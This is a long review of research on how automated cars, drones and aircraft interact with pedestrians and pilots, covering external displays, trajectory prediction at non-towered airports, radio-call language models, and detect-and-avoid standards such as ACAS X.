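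Many participants also misunderstood the drift. Asked afterwards why the car had steered to one side, about 34% gave the right answer, compared with about 10% in the pilot study. Sripada and colleagues report that another 10% blamed a technical fault or the driver. Others thought the car was reacting to them, and some of these believed that a car drifting away was steering around them. This is a dangerous mistake, because the drift was supposed to mean that the car would not stop. The participants were pressing a key at home for 35 cents, so the results show how they understood the movement, not whether they would have stepped into the road.

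Yang's (2024) University of Leeds thesis, *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, used linked simulators like those of Kalantari and colleagues. The vehicle's braking and sideways movement had more effect on pedestrians' decisions to cross than a zebra crossing did.

### Pedestrians and a car with no visible driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a car's driver to test whether it bothers people to have nobody to make eye contact with. On the Stanford University campus in 2015, one of the team drove an ordinary electric car while dressed as the driver's seat, looking out through thin fabric and steering with the bottom of the wheel. The team put fake sensors on the car, along with stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". They filmed 67 people, 49 at a crossing by the exit of a car park and 18 at a roundabout used by many cyclists. Of the 30 they interviewed,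 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 believed the car was driving itself.

On the first day the car drove conservatively. On the second it approached faster, stopped later, and then moved forward briefly just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day. When the car moved again, people slowed or stopped, looked for a driver and watched the car to work out what it would do. They seem to have been unsettled because this movement contradicted the previous one. The missing driver mattered mainly in that moment, because people had nobody to sort out the confusion with.

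Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians will behave normally around driverless cars and that designers may not need special lights to replace the driver's gaze, though they suggested that a warning might help the few who hesitate. The experiment had no ordinary car for comparison, and people on a Silicon Valley campus may know more than most about self-driving cars. One participant said that they would have reacted very negatively to a human who drove like that but were more forgiving of an autonomous car. Pedestrians already had the right of way at the car park exit, so anyone who walked in front of the car was only using that priority.

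In a virtual reality experiment, Merat and colleagues showed participants cars with an attentive driver, a driver looking down or no driver. Participants crossed in much the same way in front of all three, although they rated the attentive driver more favourably in a questionnaire afterwards. Similarly, in the Delft experiment, a fake driver reading a newspaper made no significant difference to the gaps that pedestrians accepted.

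### External displays

An external display is a set of lights, text or sounds on the outside of an automated vehicle that shows others what it is doing. Sripada and colleagues cite a count of more than 70 designs that researchers and manufacturers had proposed by 2020. Merat and colleagues describe an earlier European project that surveyed 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland who had encountered slow driverless shuttles. Respondents thought it important for the vehicle to send some message, and the one they rated highest was that it had detected them. They preferred lights and beeps to text and speech.

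In controlled tests, displays mainly save people time. In Merat and colleagues' virtual-reality experiments, participants started to cross sooner when a car showed a signal, and it made little difference whether the signal was a projection on the ground, a lamp or a band of lights. The Dutch cyclists slowed least for an automated car with a "GO" sign, though this was tested only in animations.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when the display is wrong. Sixty people each crossed a virtual street 50 times, with the scene projected around them in a room where they could walk freely. The car approached at 48 km/h from around a corner. A white band of light on its body usually started to pulse when the car was going to yield, and the researchers had told participants what this meant. The light came on a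 second before the car began to brake for one group and a second after for the other. When the light was off, the car still stopped in a third of encounters.

When the light was on, people trusted the car more and stepped into the road earlier. On the 37th crossing, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car did not slow down. It reached the crossing point in under three seconds, and 35% of participants were on the road when it arrived. Some had walked more than a metre into its path and would have been hit. Almost nobody had stepped out in front of the car when it drove on without a light, so the light was very probably why these participants did. The others waited at the edge of the road, or stepped back when they saw the car was not slowing.

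Until then the light had come on in 18 crossings, and the car had stopped each time. Someone with no other information could reasonably put the chance of a failure next time at about one in 20. In the game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car, stepping out was worthwhile only if the chance that the car would not yield was below one in 1,000. A pedestrian would need to see about 1,000 correct signals to become that confident from experience alone. Most of the trust therefore probably came from what the researchers had told participants. On a real street, a manufacturer's advertising might give people similar assurance.

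Trust fell sharply after the failure and mostly recovered within a few crossings. The group that had been getting the early signal was a little more careful afterwards and started to cross later than before. The results have two weaknesses. People take risks with virtual cars that they would not take with real ones, and the researchers excluded seven of the 60 participants for repeatedly walking in front of cars that were not stopping. The simulation also had no sound, so pedestrians could not tell from the engine note that a car was not slowing.

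A working display can still mislead someone. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up for one pedestrian while another, further along the road, thinks the signal is meant for them. Pilots face a similar problem at a non-towered airport when a call on a shared frequency refers to a different airport.

### Whether displays are needed

Researchers who doubt the need for displays argue that displays replace gestures, which were rare in the European street observations described earlier. Moore and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in the quality of encounters at a crossing with and without a driver, and Sripada and colleagues cite this study as a case against displays. The hidden-driver study points to the same conclusion. If people already cross smoothly by watching how a car moves, a display solves a problem that few people have and adds a new way for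 things to go wrong.

Supporters of displays can answer that movement is a slow signal. A pedestrian who takes 2.5 seconds to notice braking has lost much of the extra time it gave them to cross, while a light can come on before the braking starts. Hesitant people may also need displays more than the average pedestrian in these studies, who was young or used to technology. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 35. Nearly everyone in the hidden-driver study crossed without a display, but nobody measured how much sooner they would have crossed with one.

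The two sides can also interpret the same behaviour differently. Yang found that pedestrians turned their heads and looked around less when a car had a display, or when augmented reality showed its intentions. Yang treats this as a sign that displays communicate well and demand less attention. But the people who stepped out in front of a car that was not stopping had also relied on the light instead of watching the car. Looking less saves effort when the display is right, but it is dangerous when the display is wrong because pedestrians who have stopped watching the car may not notice the mistake.

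The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often displays would be wrong on real roads, which laboratory experiments cannot establish, and also on whether pedestrians would keep checking. The car in the experiment failed once in 37 crossings. A commercial system would presumably fail far less often, but people would also meet it far more often and have more time to lose the habit of checking.

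### Signals that also help opportunists

A signal that a car will yield gives the same information to a confused pedestrian and to one looking for a chance to push in. The shuttle respondents most wanted a message that the vehicle had detected them. That message removes the doubt about the driver that, in Millard-Ball's argument, makes pedestrians wait. It would reassure a nervous pedestrian who has the right of way, but it would also show an opportunist that it is safe to cross in front of a car that has the right of way.

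A designer could reduce the problem by delaying the signal until the car has started to yield. The opportunist then learns nothing new before the car gives way, and the hesitant pedestrian still gets confirmation before it stops. But in the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, people whose light came on a second after braking began stepped out later than those whose light came on a second before it. The delay also did not protect them from over-reliance, since about the same share of both groups walked out when the light first failed.

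The car could also clearly signal that it will not yield, but the experiments suggest that this is harder to communicate than yielding. When the car drove on, drifting away from pedestrians had little effect on whether they felt safe in front of it. The brief burst of speed that Zgonnikov and colleagues tested did not discourage waiting drivers from turning either.

A display that lit up every time a car yielded would solve part of this problem, because an unlit display would mean the car was not going to stop. But pedestrians would have to believe that. An automated car that detects someone in its path will brake if it can, whatever its display shows, so a pedestrian who knows this can ignore the display and step out.

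## Simulator studies and data from airports without a control tower

Pilots near a non-towered airport usually announce what they are about to do, which drivers can rarely do. An automated aircraft could therefore learn their customs from recordings of how they fly and what they say. Sundhar Vinodh Sangeetha, a robotics researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in AvBrief's *Drones Might Use Radio Calls for Separation at Non-Towered Airports* that the machine should adapt to people, who should not have to act differently because a robot is flying near them.

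### Learning the pattern from recorded flights

Most of this research uses TrajAir, a dataset of 111 days of traffic that Patrikar and colleagues recorded at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport between September 2020 and April 2021. They kept positions within 5 km of the airport's single runway and below 6,000 feet, calculated one position per second for each aircraft, and added wind data.

A program can learn the customs from these recordings without anyone writing them down. It receives 11 seconds of a flight and predicts where the aircraft will be two minutes later, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. An aeroplane at 90 knots covers about 5.6 km in two minutes and may turn twice on the way. A forecast that assumes constant speed and direction is wrong by 4.2 km on average.

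TrajAirNet, the program that Patrikar and colleagues published with the data, also uses the wind and the positions of other aircraft, and learns how much weight to give each aircraft. Its average error is 1.55 km. In some cases it correctly predicted how pilots would make room for each other. When two aircraft were on the downwind leg, it predicted that the one behind would fly further before turning. When one aircraft was joining the downwind leg, it predicted that another would extend its crosswind leg and fall in behind. But it failed to predict that a pilot joining the pattern would make a circling turn to increase the spacing.

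These errors are smaller than they would be in use, because TrajAirNet makes five guesses and the researchers count only the closest. If the guesses are wrong by 0.4, 1.1, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1 km, the recorded error is 0.4 km. This is a fair test of whether the guesses include the right possibility, since a pilot on the downwind leg may either turn or fly on. But there is no way to know in advance which guess is right, so an automated aircraft has to allow for all the likely ones.

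*ASCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) reduced the error with methods from research on self-driving cars. Its program shifts and rotates every recorded path so that the aircraft is always at the same point and heading the same way, which makes a left turn look the same wherever it happens. The program receives the aircraft's real position and heading as a separate input. In one comparison, leaving that input out raised the error from 0.60 to 0.98 km, because what a pilot does next depends heavily on where in the pattern the aircraft is.

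With the same four weeks of data, 11 seconds of history and five guesses, ASCENT had an average error of 0.58 km, compared with 1.55 km for TrajAirNet. Over all 111 days of data, ASCENT's error was 0.49 km. With 40 seconds of history and 20 guesses it fell to 0.26 km, though some of that improvement comes from having more guesses.

ASCENT forecasts each aircraft from its own path and ignores the others. Since it still beat a program that takes them into account, the test probably measures mainly how well a program has learned the traffic pattern. A lone student flying circuits counts as much in the average as two pilots working out who lands first, so a low average error doesn't show that a program has learned how pilots make room for each other.

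Prutsch and colleagues expect their program, ASCENT, to need further training for each new airport, because it has learned the location of the runway only indirectly, from where aircraft go. A pilot can look up the runway direction and fly a standard pattern at an airport they have never visited. The researchers trained ASCENT on TrajAir and tested it on other recordings from the same airport, which included aircraft more than 5 km away. The error doubled to about 1.2 km, but returned to about 0.6 km when they left out the distant aircraft.

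### Adding what pilots say

An aircraft's movement doesn't always show what its pilot intends. Just after takeoff, an aircraft that will leave to the north looks much like one that will stay in the pattern, until one of them turns. The pilot's radio call often makes the intention clear.

Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *TartanAviation*, extended the position data from Pittsburgh-Butler to 381 days and added 1,243 hours of recordings from its common traffic frequency. About 150 of those hours are loud enough to contain speech. Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, used these recordings to build a system that works in four steps:

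1. A speech-recognition model turns the call into text.
2. A language model works out which nearby aircraft made it.
3. The language model reduces the call to a label, such as landing on runway 8, joining the downwind leg for runway 26 or leaving to the north.
4. A prediction program combines the label with the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's path and calculates probabilities for where it will be two minutes later.

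Identifying the speaker is harder than at an airline airport, where crews give a full flight number in every call. The pilot of an aircraft registered as N123AB may call it "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk", the aircraft's type. The researchers therefore gave the models local context, including runway numbers, common terms, 50 labeled example calls, and the registration, type, distance and direction of every nearby aircraft. If a pilot reports being three miles south in a Cherokee, the list of nearby aircraft will often contain only one match.

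The researchers compared the results for 250 calls with labels written by people:

| | With local context | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 34% | 61% |
| Speaker identified correctly | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Intent labelled correctly | 82.8% | 32.8% |

Even with context, the transcripts contain many mistakes, but the label depends on only a few words. About one call in six still gets the wrong label.

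In a week of recordings from June, the system's average error was 0.49 km, compared with 1.39 km for TrajAirNet. Calls up to ten minutes old were still useful, presumably because a pilot who has announced a landing on runway 8 usually still plans to land there. The error was 0.48 km when the system had the pilot's intent from a call and 0.58 km when it had no usable call.

The radio's share of the improvement is harder to determine. When Sangeetha and colleagues retrained their program without the labels, the error rose by 0.60 km. When they shuffled the labels among aircraft and used the original program, it rose by only 0.16 km. This is odd, because a program that relies on labels should do worse with wrong ones than a program trained without any. The retrained version may have been weak for other reasons, or the shuffled labels may often have been right by chance, since many pilots announce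 the same thing.

Programs that use only movement have also had errors as low as the radio system's, or lower. ASCENT's error of 0.49 km on all 111 days matches that of the radio system, although the test data and the number of guesses differed. Sangeetha and colleagues report that GooDFlight, an earlier movement-only program, had errors of 0.40 and 0.48 km in two weeks of data, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 km for their radio system. They expect radio calls to improve a program like GooDFlight too, but couldn't test this because its code isn't public.

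### How large the remaining error is

Sangeetha and colleagues compare their result with a proposed standard that requires automated aircraft to keep a separation of at least 1,500 feet (457 m) near airports. Their predictions were off by 486 m on average, which is more than this separation, and a quarter were off by more than 578 m.

If the error were in the worst direction, an automated aircraft would have to stay 943 m from the predicted position to be sure of keeping 457 m from the real one. To allow for three-quarters of the errors, it would need 1,035 m. Pilots usually fly the downwind leg within about a mile of the runway, so a margin like that around every aircraft would leave little of the pattern free. The automated aircraft would then have the same problem as the freezing robot, except that it cannot stop and wait. In practice it would do better than this suggests, because it would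 keep updating its forecasts, which are more accurate over shorter times.

In June 2026, Georgia Tech (2026) reported that radio calls had cut the average error from nearly a kilometre to about 400 m, just under the limit. Many individual errors could still be above it.

Nobody has yet used the system to fly an aircraft. The researchers compared its predictions with recordings in which every pilot was reacting to other people. If an automated aircraft joined the pattern, the pilots behind it might slow down, extend their downwind leg or try to land first, and recordings made without it can't show which they would do.

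### A planner that follows the pattern and makes room

Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023), in *SoRTS*, went a step further and let a program choose what to do. SoRTS plans by tree search. It imagines a manoeuvre, then a response by the nearest aircraft, then its own next manoeuvre, and so on, and discards any sequence that leads to a collision. There are 252 possible manoeuvres, each a combination of speed, climb or descent, and turn that lasts 20 seconds. Nobody could check every sequence, so the program uses a score to decide which manoeuvre to explore next:

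$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c_1 P_S(s,a) + c_2 P_R(s,a)$$

- $Q$ is the average result so far of trying manoeuvre $a$ in situation $s$. Results are better in places where recorded pilots flew often in similar wind.
- $P_S$ reflects how likely a pilot would be to do this with the other aircraft where they are, according to a prediction program trained on TrajAir.
- $P_R$ reflects how well the manoeuvre fits the standard traffic pattern.
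- $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weights, which were 2 and 5 in the study.

Suppose two aircraft are about to merge onto the same leg. Cutting in has given slightly better results so far (0.6 against 0.5 for yielding) because it is shorter, and both manoeuvres fit the pattern equally well (0.1). The learned term is 0.7 for yielding and 0.1 for cutting in. With the learned term weighted by 2 and the pattern term by 5, yielding scores 0.5 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 2.4 and cutting in scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the program explores yielding first. The learned term for a manoeuvre shrinks each time the program tries it, so the search can still depart from custom if yielding turns out badly. The program finally flies the manoeuvre it explored most.

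The researchers tested SoRTS with 26 pilots, who averaged 986 flight hours. Each pilot landed a simulated aircraft at a non-towered airport three times while a second aircraft tried to land on the same runway. The second aircraft was flown by a person, SoRTS, or a simpler planner that used the same two kinds of custom as SoRTS but looked only one manoeuvre ahead. After each landing, the pilots rated the other aircraft on a five-point scale.

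The 26 participating pilots' ratings of SoRTS and of the human pilot did not differ significantly for either efficiency or safety, and the simpler planner scored lower on both. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between SoRTS and the human. SoRTS did stray significantly further from the standard path than the human pilot. Both generally kept at least 300 m from the participant. The simpler planner came closer than that more often, but the difference was not significant.

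The pilots' trust in the other aircraft correlated most strongly with how comfortable they felt (0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation), followed by smooth flying (0.81), predictability (0.77) and keeping to FAA guidelines (0.76). The correlations were weaker for cooperativeness (0.65) and perceived risk of collision (−0.56). This gives designers some reason to make an automated aircraft fly smoothly and conventionally even when a less conventional path would be just as safe. But the pilots answered all these questions on one form, and feeling comfortable with another aircraft is hard to separate from trusting it.

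Pilots may care less about who is flying the aircraft near them. In a small survey of pilots in college flight training, willingness to fly did not change significantly with how nearby uncrewed aircraft were controlled (Ryan 2026, *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*).

To test busier situations, Navarro and colleagues ran simulations in which the same program flew every aircraft. The aircraft started 10 km from the airport and all tried to land. An aircraft failed if it came within 200 m of another, strayed off course or took too long.

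| Aircraft | SoRTS: succeeded | SoRTS: came too close | Simpler planner: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 4.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 12.7% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 13.0% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 16.4% | 69.4% |

Looking ahead clearly helped, but the failure rates are far too high for real flying. In the tests with five aircraft, 82 of 500 aircraft came within 200 m of another. One reason may be that SoRTS considers the responses of only the nearest aircraft. The tests were also harder than ordinary traffic at a small airport, because all the aircraft set off for the runway at the same time and from the same distance.

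In another way they were too easy, because SoRTS assumes perfect information about every other aircraft's position and intention. The radio system could supply the intentions, but it mislabels one call in six, and no published test has combined it with SoRTS.

### Language models that listen for danger

A program that understands radio calls could also help human pilots. Sangeetha suggests in Georgia Tech's announcement that a computer could monitor the radio and the traffic and warn pilots before an accident. In a related study, *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) tested language models for reviewing the traffic after a flight.

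The first case was a real recording from Half Moon Bay Airport in California. One pilot was flying straight in to land while another was in the pattern. The second pilot said they would turn "after the traffic on short final", then turned towards the runway while the first was still about two miles out. The first pilot warned of having to abandon the landing, and the second moved aside. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the radio transcript, the weather, the aircraft tracks and a chart of the area, and correctly identified a right-of-way violation.

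For a larger test, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write radio exchanges for 100 invented situations at the same airport, and people with flying experience checked them. They used six as examples and 94 as the test. In 63 of the 94 there was some danger, such as a missing position report or two aircraft on final at once. Six language models read only the transcript and the weather report, and classified each situation as normal or dangerous. These are the results of each model's best run:

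| Model | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 0.0% |

Darrell and colleagues tried six ways of giving the instructions and picked the best runs by their results on the same 94 situations, so those runs overstate the models' performance. Mistral-7B did much worse when it received examples and had to reason step by step. The test also included only 31 normal situations, so a model that raised no false alarms could still do so in up to 10% of normal situations.

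False alarms would be a bigger problem at a real airport, where most traffic is uneventful. Suppose one situation in 100 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 situations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 97 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 640 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight would be genuine, and for GPT-5.4 about one in 33. Someone reviewing recordings the next day could tolerate that many false alarms, but a pilot on final approach would probably start ignoring the warnings. A live warning would also have to come quickly. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 7.5 seconds per situation, during which an aeroplane at 90 knots flies about 350 m.

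### Rule-breakers, radio calls and silent aircraft

None of these studies tested pilots who break the rules on purpose. One participant in the simulator study did not follow the standard pattern, and SoRTS still landed properly, while the simpler planner crossed the runway twice. But that pilot wasn't trying to take advantage of SoRTS, and the researchers did not measure whether pilots pushed in front of it more than in front of a person. SoRTS learned to make room from pilots who expected others to do the same. A pilot who learned that an automated aircraft always makes room could take advantage of it, as some pedestrians in virtual reality did with cars that always stopped.

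A pilot may also say one thing and do another, usually by mistake. Shuffling the labels is the closest thing to a test of this, and it raised the average error by only 0.16 km. But an average over a week of flights is weak evidence about one aircraft that announces the downwind leg and flies straight to the runway.

An automated aircraft will also have to make radio calls. In 2022, Carnegie Mellon University announced an AI pilot designed to talk to pilots and controllers (General Aviation News, 2022). An emergency landing system already makes simple automatic calls, and *Autonomous Aircraft Tune In To CTAF* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the Georgia Tech team is now exploring position reports generated by the aircraft. But Sangeetha and colleagues describe it as an open question how to generate correct and informative calls.

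*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to write the controller's messages at an airport with a tower. In one example, the real controller told a pilot which aircraft to follow, but the model cleared the pilot to land without mentioning that aircraft. A human rater gave the model's message full marks, including for safety. A radio call can therefore sound right even when it omits traffic the pilot needs to know about.

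The largest gap is aircraft that lack a position transmitter or a radio. The equipment at Pittsburgh-Butler started recording the radio only when its receiver picked up an aircraft within 10 km. If a pilot with a radio but no transmitter flew there alone, and radar did not pick up the aircraft either, the equipment would record nothing. If other aircraft were nearby, it would record the pilot's call, but the language model would have to choose the speaker from a list that did not include the right aircraft. The model could answer "Unknown", but it might match a call from one Cherokee to another Cherokee on the list, and the system would then predict a turn by the wrong aircraft. In the test of danger warnings, aircraft without radios appeared only when another pilot mentioned them. If nobody has seen such an aircraft, it will not appear in the transcript, and an automated aircraft can find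 it only with its own sensors.

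## Aircraft that do not broadcast: detection tests and the dispute over right of way

Human pilots also have to look for aircraft that neither broadcast nor use the radio, and researchers have measured how often pilots spot these aircraft. The results show how safe the present arrangement is, and regulators can use them to decide how good a drone's sensors need to be.

### How often pilots see each other

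*Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) reported tests by Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty-four pilots each flew a small aeroplane around a triangular course for about 45 minutes, with a safety pilot beside them. The 24 pilots thought the study was about workload. Three times during each flight, a twin-engined Cessna passed close by, 500 feet above or below. Only two pilots realised that the Cessna was part of the test, neither until after the third pass.

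The participants saw the Cessna in 36 of 64 encounters (56%), at a median distance of 1.8 km. The safety pilots estimated that participants looked outside 60% of the time on average, but those who looked out more were no better at finding the Cessna. Andrews suggested that participants searched during only part of the time they spent looking outside.

In clear air, the results fit a simple formula for the chance of spotting an aircraft in any one second:

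$$\lambda = \beta\,\frac{A}{r^2}$$

- $A$ is the area of the aircraft that the pilot could see.
- $r$ is its distance.
- $\beta$ measures how effectively the pilot searches. Andrews estimated it at 17,000 for pilots with no warning.

A pilot has a 3.2% chance per second of seeing a light aircraft that shows 70 square feet at one nautical mile (1.85 km). At half the distance the chance is four times as high, so a faster approach makes detection less likely by leaving less time at close range. With visibility of 20 nautical miles, the formula predicts that a pilot on a collision course has an 85% chance of seeing the other aircraft at least 12 seconds before impact at a closing speed of 120 knots. The chance falls to 33% at 240 knots and 14% at 360 knots.

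An alert makes other aircraft much easier to find. Andrews (1984), in *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Performance with TCAS II*, analysed how well pilots found other aircraft with the help of TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system that shows pilots where to look. The later report compared the two sets of tests and concluded that one second of searching with an alert was worth about eight without one. If an alert comes 42 seconds before a collision at 240 knots, the chance of seeing the other aircraft with 12 seconds to spare rises from 33% to about 95%. Most of the difficulty is therefore in knowing where to look, and a broadcast from the other aircraft can provide that information.

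The Australian air safety investigator had reached a similar view of unaided searching in *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle* (Hobbs, 1991). According to a summary by the investigator's successor, the ATSB, the review gave unalerted see and avoid a limited role as a last resort at low closing speeds, and called it "completely unsuitable as a primary traffic separation method for scheduled services". Australia's aviation regulator declined to rule it out altogether, arguing in a reply published by the ATSB that a ban would require controlled airspace wherever scheduled services fly, at a cost out of proportion to the risk.

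### Newer tests with helicopters and a drone

*Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) describes more recent flight tests in Mississippi. It comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The FAA had not finished reviewing the report when ASSURE updated it in October 2025. Pilots from a university flight school wore eye-tracking glasses and learned the purpose of the test only afterwards. The other aircraft was normally about 500 feet below them.

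| Other aircraft | Encounters | Seen | Average distance when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplane, overtaken | 60 | 55 | 2.5 km |
| Helicopter, overtaken | 33 | 15 | 1.4 km |
| Helicopter, head-on | 24 | 6 | 0.8 km |
| Helicopter, crossing from the left | 11 | 8 | 1.4 km |
| Helicopter, crossing from the right | 11 | 4 | 1.9 km |
| Large drone, overtaken | 50 | 22 | 0.6 km |

The first row is the easiest case because the pilots approached the aeroplane from behind at a closing speed of about 43 knots, which gave them plenty of time to find it. In the head-on encounters with the helicopter, the closing speed averaged 110 knots, so a pilot who saw it at 0.8 km had about 15 seconds left. Three-quarters of the pilots never saw it.

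Pilots also missed more helicopters on the right. They sit in the left-hand seat, and the nose and instrument panel block much of the view to the other side. When two aircraft converge, US rules give priority to the one on the right, so a pilot has to yield to traffic on the side that is harder to see. (With only 11 encounters on each side, the difference in the table could be due to chance.)

The drone was a 60% scale model of a Piper Cub with a wingspan of 5.5 m, far larger than most delivery drones. If a small drone has a visible area of 3 square feet, the 1991 formula gives a pilot a 3.2% chance per second of seeing it only once it is about 380 m away. An aeroplane approaching at 90 knots covers that distance in eight seconds. The formula is less reliable at such short range, but ASSURE also states that pilots typically cannot see small drones.

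### Cameras, microphones and radar

A drone can look for other aircraft in several ways, all with drawbacks. GAO gathered accounts from drone companies, pilots' groups and researchers. Cameras can cover the whole sky around a drone, and one avionics manufacturer considered them better than a human observer at finding hard-to-see aircraft. But cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, and clouds can block their view.

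Acoustic sensors are sensitive microphones. Different propellers make different sounds, so software can compare what the microphones pick up with a library of recordings to identify the type of aircraft and its rough direction. The microphones work best in quiet, remote places because they also pick up wind and motorway noise. One company has FAA approval to combine them with ADS-B, and its drones steer away from other aircraft automatically.

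Ground radar works day and night, but it has a short range and is hard to move, so drones that rely on it have to stay in one area. Radar carried on the drone would avoid this problem, but it needs power. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, doubling the range takes 16 times the power if nothing else changes. Any extra sensor also adds weight, which makes a drone more dangerous if it hits something.

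Suppose a light aircraft flies straight towards a drone at 100 knots. The drone needs five seconds to detect it and decide what to do, and then moves sideways at 25 m/s. To stay 2,000 feet (610 m) away, the drone has to detect the aircraft at about 1.65 km. To stay 500 feet away, it has to detect the aircraft at about 600 m. The separation that regulators require therefore largely determines how powerful, heavy and expensive the sensors must be.

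### How far "well clear" is

US law requires pilots to keep well clear of each other but gives no distance. A human pilot can judge this case by case, whereas detect and avoid software needs a number. Two standards bodies, RTCA and ASTM International, have supplied some:

| Standard | Horizontal | Vertical | Time to closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTCA, larger drones, other aircraft is cooperative | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s |
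| RTCA, larger drones, other aircraft is non-cooperative | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none |
| ASTM, small drones | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | none |

The time in the first row makes the protected space larger when two aircraft approach each other quickly. At a closing speed of 250 knots, the protected space extends about 2.6 nautical miles ahead of the drone, compared with 0.66 nautical miles if the time were left out.

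A drone is allowed to come closer to a non-cooperative aircraft than to a cooperative one, even though the non-cooperative aircraft is harder to detect. A drone receives a cooperative aircraft's position by radio from many miles away, but it has to find a non-cooperative one with its own sensors. If the larger volume applied to both, many drones could not carry a radar powerful enough to comply. Non-cooperative aircraft are also usually slower, because faster aircraft mostly fly where the rules require a transmitter, so a drone needs less warning of them. The smaller volume leaves less margin for error with the pilots whose movements the drone has the least information about.

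### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

Once a drone has detected another aircraft, it has to decide whether and how to move. The older TCAS on airliners uses fixed rules, such as issuing a warning when the estimated time to collision falls below a threshold. ACAS X is a newer family of systems that includes versions for airliners, larger drones and small drones. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best action for every situation:

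$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s') \,\Big]$$

- $s$ is the situation, including the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and any manoeuvre already under way.
- $a$ is an action, such as climbing, descending, turning or doing nothing.
- $c$ is the immediate cost of that action.
- $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next.
- $J$ is the total expected cost from that situation onwards.

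As in sequential chicken, the computer works backwards from the end of the encounter. It does this in advance and stores the results in tables, which the system looks up during flight.

Suppose a light aircraft will pass 300 feet above a drone in 20 seconds. The drone can manoeuvre now or wait 10 seconds and check again. A near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a manoeuvre carries 10. There is a 10% chance that the light aircraft starts to descend during the wait. If it does, a late manoeuvre leaves a 5% chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 points. If it stays level, the drone does nothing, and the remaining 0.1% risk of a near collision adds 1 point. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 points. Manoeuvring now has an expected penalty of 11 points, 10 for the manoeuvre and 1 for the remaining risk, so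 the drone should wait. If the chance of a descent were 20%, the expected penalty for waiting would be 12.8 points and the drone should manoeuvre at once.

ACAS X therefore avoids some of the excess caution of systems that assume the worst case, but its decisions depend on accurate probabilities. A glider circling in rising air or a crop duster at the end of a field turns far more often than an aeroplane in cruise. If the designers' model reflected mainly cruising aircraft, the system would act too late near gliders and crop dusters.

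Two airliners with collision-avoidance systems also exchange messages, so that one climbs while the other descends. If this cut the risk of a late manoeuvre in the example from 5% to 0.5%, the penalty for waiting would be only 3.8 points even with a 20% chance of a descent, and the drone could leave the other aircraft alone for longer. Without coordination, a pilot who sees the drone at the last moment may dive in the same direction as the drone. The same can happen with most light aircraft that broadcast, because ADS-B Out reports an aircraft's position but doesn't coordinate manoeuvres.

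A silent aircraft adds a second problem, because the drone has to estimate the aircraft's movement from its own sensors. An error of one degree in a radar's vertical angle makes an aircraft one nautical mile away appear about 100 feet too high or too low. ACAS X handles such uncertainty by averaging the penalty for each action over all the situations that fit the measurements. If doing nothing would lead to a near collision 80% of the time when the light aircraft is descending, the drone should manoeuvre whenever it estimates more than about a 1% chance of descent. With a poor sensor, it can rarely rule out a descent with that much confidence, so it will often manoeuvre unnecessarily.

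FAA officials told GAO that work on using ACAS for drones flying beyond the operator's sight was at an early stage. The FAA has funded a version for drones under 55 pounds, which Lincoln Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE are developing.

### How good a drone has to be

A drone should be at least as good at avoiding collisions as two human pilots. ASSURE used its flight tests to estimate how well two pilots do this. Its simulations drew encounters from a statistical model of low-altitude traffic and counted near collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then calculated a risk ratio, the number of near collisions when pilots look out for each other divided by the number when nobody reacts. A ratio of 0.3 means that pilots prevent 70% of near collisions.

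The result depends on how long a pilot takes to start turning after seeing the other aircraft, and on how sharply they turn. These are the ratios for two light aeroplanes:

| Pilot's reaction | One pilot looks out | Both look out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds, standard turn | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 3 seconds, standard turn | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 6 seconds, three times as sharp | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 3 seconds, three times as sharp | 0.50 | 0.25 |

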